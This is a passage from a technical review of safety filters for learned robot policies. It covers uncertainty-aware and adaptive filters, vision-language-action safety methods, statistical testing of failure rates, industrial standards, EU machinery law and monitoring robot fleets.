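Without any crashes to learn from, the original filter did no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, measuring uncertainty made no difference.

In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 starting positions.

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
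|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a measure that doesn't separate out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last row shows why the subtraction in u matters. Without it, the filter counts noise as lack of knowledge, so it fails slightly less often but leaves over a quarter of the runs unfinished. When Seo and colleagues varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the original filter and 22% with UNISafe.

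Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm that played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it collapse. The training data consisted of 720 runs, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the original filter but only 8% with UNISafe. Because every replayed run had ended in failure, this test doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a safe run. In a separate demonstration, a person operating the arm by remote control could still remove blocks with UNISafe switched on. The arrangement of the tower varied only slightly throughout.

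### When disagreement falls as the error grows

UNISafe relies on the networks disagreeing when the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They let latent world models predict 50 steps without new images, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the robot's predicted and actual body positions.

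From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the predicted latent states drift back toward familiar regions, where the networks agree. On a similar task, an ensemble that predicted physical states directly became unstable and showed high uncertainty instead. The evidence for the drift is mostly visual, and they call it an observation rather than a definitive finding, but they measured the growing gap between disagreement and error directly. The models also overestimated reward.

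UNISafe is partly protected against this problem because V keeps the lowest value along a predicted run. A single uncertain step is therefore enough to mark the run as unsafe, even if every later step looks familiar. But Berger and colleagues found that errors also grew from familiar starting states, where the disagreement was low throughout. UNISafe, which trains V on predicted runs of up to 30 steps, would not detect these errors.

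Predictions from familiar states stayed accurate when the model received a new image at every step. A robot has these images while it runs and can use them to check how accurate the model is.

### Checking predictions against new images

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, published in September 2026, use the new images to adjust the filter. At each step, their program does the following:

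1. It encodes the new image and measures the distance between the resulting latent state z and the prediction ẑ from the previous step.
2. It updates a radius q by adaptive conformal prediction, aiming for 20% of the errors to exceed q. The radius can't grow beyond a limit set from earlier recordings.
3. It predicts the next latent state for the proposed action.
4. It searches all latent states within q of that prediction for the lowest V.
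5. If this lowest value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and V is 0.4 at the predicted state. If recent predictions were accurate, q is small and the lowest value nearby might be 0.35, so the robot continues. If they were poor, the search covers a larger region and might find a value of 0.1, so the backup policy acts. At the start of a run, before the program has recorded any errors, it uses the largest radius.

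Cao and Bansal tested the adaptive filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks made similar predictions there because they had all learned the normal speed, and the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter detected that the car was moving farther than predicted and steered it away in time.

In a second simulation, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. Cao and Bansal then made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its images. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar. The adaptive filter completed the task more often than any other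 method.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed runs with each filter under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the adaptive filter still prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best method. In the example they examined, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold, probably because an old image still looks familiar. The adaptive filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others, but within the 67 milliseconds allowed by the arm's control rate.

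The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a 100-step run with the settings from the arm simulation, that limit is 47% of the steps, with 95% probability. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier recordings, which may be false once the filter starts to intervene.

Berger and colleagues' findings also point to a problem with this filter. Comparing predictions with images corrects the estimate of where the robot will be one step from now, but V still comes from long predictions made without images. A hidden error in those predictions can make V too high across the whole region the filter searches. The comparison also takes place in latent space, so if the encoder omits a hazard, the hazard is missing from both z and ẑ, and the measured error stays small.

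The adaptive filter also can react only after it observes an error, whereas UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it. Combining the two could catch more failures, but the robot might then stall even more often.

### Long tasks with vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that one mistake in perception can affect a long sequence of later actions, and that safety benchmarks haven't kept up with what the models can do. The SafeLIBERO benchmark places obstacles in a simulated arm's workspace and includes a separate group of longer tasks, called Long.

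*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA model inside a world model that predicts video. A second network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for contact. The world model predicts eight steps at a time, and its errors build up from one group to the next. Training occasionally freezes the input images to improve tolerance of flawed input. On the easier level of SafeLIBERO, the share of runs that finished the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. This figure averages all four groups of tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect on long tasks.

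*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing safety costs throughout training makes policies too cautious, especially on long tasks. It therefore limits safety interventions to states that a reachability critic classifies as infeasible. Its tests included navigation and fetching tasks from the Safety-CHORES benchmark.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports the clearest results on long tasks. The method works with π0.5, a VLA model that plans ten actions at a time. The model starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan over ten rounds. In each round, the method computes the gripper's path and makes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition at every step. The model then continues from the corrected plan, so later rounds can adapt to the change.

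English and colleagues compared this with AEGIS, a filter that corrects each action separately once the model has finished planning.

| SafeLIBERO, all tasks | AEGIS | Correction during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Runs that completed the task | 68.1% | 81.6% |

The gains were largest on the Long tasks, where English and colleagues say the arm drifts furthest from the situations in its training data.

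The tasks are long, but each prediction covers only ten actions, and the plan need not end in a state from which the arm can stay safe. This matters less for an arm that can stop quickly among fixed obstacles than for a fast vehicle. The simulator also gave the method the obstacles' exact positions, so the results don't show how well the method would work if it had to find them in camera images.

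## Testing whether a policy is safe enough for long use

Most of the experiments described so far compare methods over runs of a few seconds or minutes. Someone approving a finished policy needs to know how often that policy will fail over months of work.

### What to measure

An average cost can hide rare failures, and the curves in research papers often hide even more because they also average over several trained policies. Suppose a team trains five policies with different random seeds and tests each for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. Four never fail, but the fifth falls over once, at step 900, and lies on the floor for the last 100 steps. The average over all 100 episodes is one unsafe step, or only 0.01 if the simulator ends each episode at the first fall. Both averages are far below a budget of 25, so the curve stays close to zero. Yet the fifth policy fell in 5% of its episodes, and a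 robot would run only one of the five policies.

The share of runs with at least one failure is more informative. Mestres and colleagues plot this share for their humanoid and drone, but average it over five seeds. An evaluator should ask what the share is for the one policy that will run on the robot.

The time to first failure matters for long use, but most test runs end before anything fails. Suppose 100 runs of up to 10 hours include two failures, one after 3 hours and one after 7. The robot worked for 990 hours in total, so if the failure rate is constant, a good estimate is one failure per 495 hours. Averaging the two failure times gives only 5 hours, because it leaves out the 98 runs without a failure. If failures cluster late in the runs, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a run, perhaps because the motors heat up.

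Measuring the worst violation in physical units, such as impact speed, distinguishes a light touch from a crash. The worst violation cannot decrease as runs are added, so it can be compared fairly only between tests of the same size.

If the robot will keep learning on the job, the evaluator also needs the number of failures during training. This count should include failures in the initial data, which some published counts leave out.

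For a policy with a safety filter, the evaluator should know how often the filter changes an action, by how much, and how often it finds no acceptable action. A simulated test with the filter switched off is also useful. If the policy then fails in nearly every run, the robot's safety depends almost entirely on the filter.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound

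p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. For ten clean runs, which is about the size of some hardware tests described earlier, the exact bound is 26%.

If the test includes one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3. In the example with 990 hours, the bound is 6.3/990 per hour, or one failure per 157 hours, which is about three times the best estimate of the failure rate.

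The same rule applies to running time. To show that a robot fails less than once per million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and 1,000 robots would take 125 days. If only hard stops are dangerous and the robot makes one per hour, the tester could instead test 3 million hard stops. One robot making a hard stop every ten seconds would finish in 347 days, but this test would miss every failure that happens at other times.

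The runs also have to be independent with respect to the risk being tested. Suppose some robots may leave the factory with a weak brake, and three robots each run for a million hours without a failure. The test covers only three brakes, so up to 63% of the robots could still have a weak one.

Choosing the best of several policies by their test results also weakens the evidence that the chosen policy is safe. Suppose each of 20 candidates fails in 7% of runs. A single candidate has a 2.7% chance of getting through 50 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 42%. A tester who reported only that candidate's results would wrongly put its failure rate below 6%. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs avoids this error.

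### Estimating rare failures in simulation

Each simulated run takes little compute, but estimating the probability of a rare failure may take an impractical number of runs. Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds five standard deviations, which happens in about 3 of every 10 million flights. Ordinary simulation would need about 350 million flights to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

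*Importance sampling* makes the failure common in simulation and then corrects the estimate. The program draws gusts from a distribution centered on five standard deviations instead of zero, so about half of the simulated flights crash. It gives each crash a weight equal to the gust's real probability density divided by its density in the test. A gust of exactly five standard deviations has a weight of e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. The average weight over all flights, with safe flights counted as zero, estimates the real crash probability. In this example, 570 flights give the same precision as 350 million ordinary ones.

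However, the tester has to know where the failures are. If an equally strong gust from the other side also brings the drone down, the true probability is twice the estimate. The program would almost never draw such a gust, so the results would not reveal the mistake.

*Multilevel splitting* needs less knowledge of this kind. The tester defines a series of stages on the way to failure, such as a shrinking stopping margin. Simulations run until some reach the first stage, then the program starts many copies from those states and repeats this for each later stage. If a tenth of the runs reach each next stage, the estimated probability of passing six stages is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate takes only a few thousand runs. The stages must reflect the real danger. In the wall example, distance alone would be a poor measure, because a fast robot can be bound to crash while it is still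 far away. The method also has trouble with an unknown that stays fixed during a run, such as a weak brake, because all copies of a run share the same brake.

Other programs search for disturbances that make the policy fail. They are good at finding faults, but they don't estimate the probability of failure, and a search that finds no failures doesn't show that the policy is safe.

All these estimates depend on the simulator being right about extreme conditions and how often they occur. If the simulator leaves out a sensor fault that causes a crash every 10,000 hours, an estimate of one crash per million hours is about 100 times too low. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Vignola and colleagues note a similar limit for scenario optimization, which checks a solution against sampled conditions. The method's bound on the chance of a violation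 holds only for the distribution the designer specified.

Wang and colleagues add that a simulated evaluation is good evidence only if the simulator is independent enough of the system under test and covers the conditions of use. A policy trained in a learned model may have exploited the model's errors, and a test in the same model would repeat those errors. A tester can compare the simulator with recorded data on common events, such as how often the stopping margin drops below 10 cm. If the simulator is wrong about these events, its crash estimate is not credible, though being right about them does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

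### From twenty seconds to months

A robot that works 2,000 hours a year does the equivalent of 360,000 benchmark episodes of 20 seconds, without a reset after each one.

Resets hide much of what goes wrong in long use, because heat, wear and dirt build up on a real robot, while each new simulated episode starts with cool motors, unworn joints and a clean camera lens. Running many robots briefly doesn't solve this. If a brake becomes too weak after 1,500 hours, testing 1,000 new robots for 3,000 hours each would find the problem, but testing a million new robots for three hours each would not, although both tests total 3 million hours. Testers can save time by fitting worn parts, but they have to guess which parts will matter.

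The surroundings change as well. Someone polishes the floor or moves a shelf, and people who have become used to the robot walk closer to it. A test without failures before the change may not apply afterward. Such changes also affect many robots at once. If a warehouse has 100 robots with the same policy and a new floor coating doubles their stopping distance, they may all fail on the same day. The site needs a plan for simultaneous failures even if the average failure rate over a year is low.

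### What industrial standards measure

Industrial engineers usually calculate an emergency stop's failure rate from its parts instead of waiting millions of hours to approve it. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, the calculation uses the quality of the components, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults that self-tests detect, according to IFA (2017), the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance. Engineers must also guard against common causes, such as overheating, that can disable two backup channels together. The calculation gives an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which determines one of five performance levels. The table uses the ranges that Certifico, a website on machine safety, lists for each level. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the upper end of each range.

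| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this edition assigns default levels to individual safety functions. The emergency stop has level c. Level d applies to the protective stop, triggered by a device such as a light curtain, and to the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

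ISO's (2025) preview of the first part also lists functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, and a procedure for measuring both. These address the problem of the robot that can no longer stop before it reaches the wall. But the standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover robots in homes or shops.

### Why a performance level doesn't measure a policy

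A protective stop at performance level d averages less than one dangerous failure per million hours, meaning a failure that would prevent it from stopping the robot when triggered. This rate doesn't cover how often a policy drives the robot toward a person or how often a learned filter accepts a dangerous action.

The calculation deals with random hardware failures. IFA distinguishes these from systematic faults, which exist from the design onward and include software errors. A frozen policy's mistakes are systematic faults, because its weights don't wear out and the same input gives the same wrong output on every robot (apart from any deliberate randomness). Two backup channels running copies of the same network would make the same mistake together. The failure rate therefore depends on how often the robot meets situations that the network handles badly, which no component data sheet lists.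 DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) reports that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for AI.

The practical solution is to add conventional safety functions around the policy. For example, a laser scanner and a brake with a known performance level can stop a wheeled robot whatever its policy does. If the scanner's range covers the full stopping distance, a bad decision by the policy delays the robot but doesn't injure anyone, so developers need far less evidence that the policy itself is safe.

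Stopping a robot works as a safeguard only if the robot is safe once stopped, and a humanoid that loses power falls over. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't address the hazards of robots that balance actively. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for legged and wheeled balancing robots in industry, which was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It excludes robots under continuous human control, and a second part will cover how to integrate balancing robots into workplaces. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives the project a three-year timeline from July 2025, so the standard seems unlikely to be finished before mid-2028.

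### What European law requires of learned behavior

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has a separate category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers must have an outside body assess these components, as a European Parliament summary confirms. The category covers only systems that ensure safety functions, so it could include a learned filter that protects people, but probably not a learned task policy supervised by conventional safety functions.

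It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that no longer changes after training. The testing company Intertek thinks it may (*Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*), but that is not an official interpretation.

Several of the regulation's requirements concern long use. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from intended changes in the machine's behavior over its life. The machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This could be a problem for filters that loosen their own limits as they collect data, because the manufacturer would have to show that no such change can be dangerous. The manufacturer must also tell users which parts wear out and when to replace them.

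The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the law's text on EUR-Lex, they must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on those rules by 2 September 2027.

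### Monitoring the robot at work

No test covers everything a robot will encounter over months of use, so the operator has to keep measuring. At a minimum, the Machinery Regulation requires the control systems of machines with self-evolving behavior to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and retain it for a year. For machines in general, a log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. A useful log also records the signs in this table, which precede many failures.

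| Warning sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Measured braking falls toward the lowest value the filter assumes | worn brake, slippery floor | lower the speed limit, then repair or clean |
| Prediction errors repeatedly exceed the safety margin | new load, changed floor, delayed sensor | stop and find the cause |
| The filter intervenes more often | unfamiliar situations, declining hardware | slow down and examine the recordings |
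| The filter stops intervening | broken sensor, disabled filter | stop and test the filter |
| The filter finds no acceptable action | the robot has left the conditions it was designed for | stop and investigate |

The log should record actual prediction errors as well as ensemble disagreement, because disagreement can stay low while the error grows. It should also record the smallest stopping margin of each shift, because near misses are much more frequent than crashes and so reveal a change sooner.

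An alarm threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a filter normally intervenes an average of 20 times a day, and the interventions are independent of each other. The standard deviation is then √20, or about 4.5, and an alarm set at 34 interventions would go off by chance on about 0.3% of days. One robot would have about one false alarm a year, but a fleet of 1,000 would have about three a day. For the fleet, the operator could require a high count on two days in a row, though this would delay the response to a real problem.

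A single serious failure may be reason enough to stop the whole fleet, because the robots share a policy and the others may make the same mistake as soon as they meet the same situation. An early failure also casts doubt on the manufacturer's safety claim. Suppose the manufacturer claims less than one failure per million hours, and a fleet of 1,000 robots has its first failure within 100 hours. The fleet has then worked for at most 100,000 hours in total. If the claim were true, the chance of any failure in that time would be less than 10%. The chance of two or more would be less than 0.5%, so a second failure in that time would practically refute the claim.

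A humanoid may have to crouch before it can stop safely, and this maneuver needs testing as well.

Retraining is the right response only if the hardware is sound and the surroundings have changed permanently. If a brake is worn, retraining would teach the policy to compensate for a part that keeps getting worse. A retrained policy is a new policy, so the old one's failure-free hours are no longer direct evidence of safety. The operator can first replay recorded situations and let the new policy compute actions while the old one still controls the robot. This reveals obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show which states the robot would reach under the new policy.

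The new policy should therefore start on a few robots under supervision. If ten robots each work 300 hours without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the policy fails less than once per 1,000 hours, provided the ten are typical of the rest. The operator then has to decide whether that rate is low enough to use the policy on the next hundred robots.
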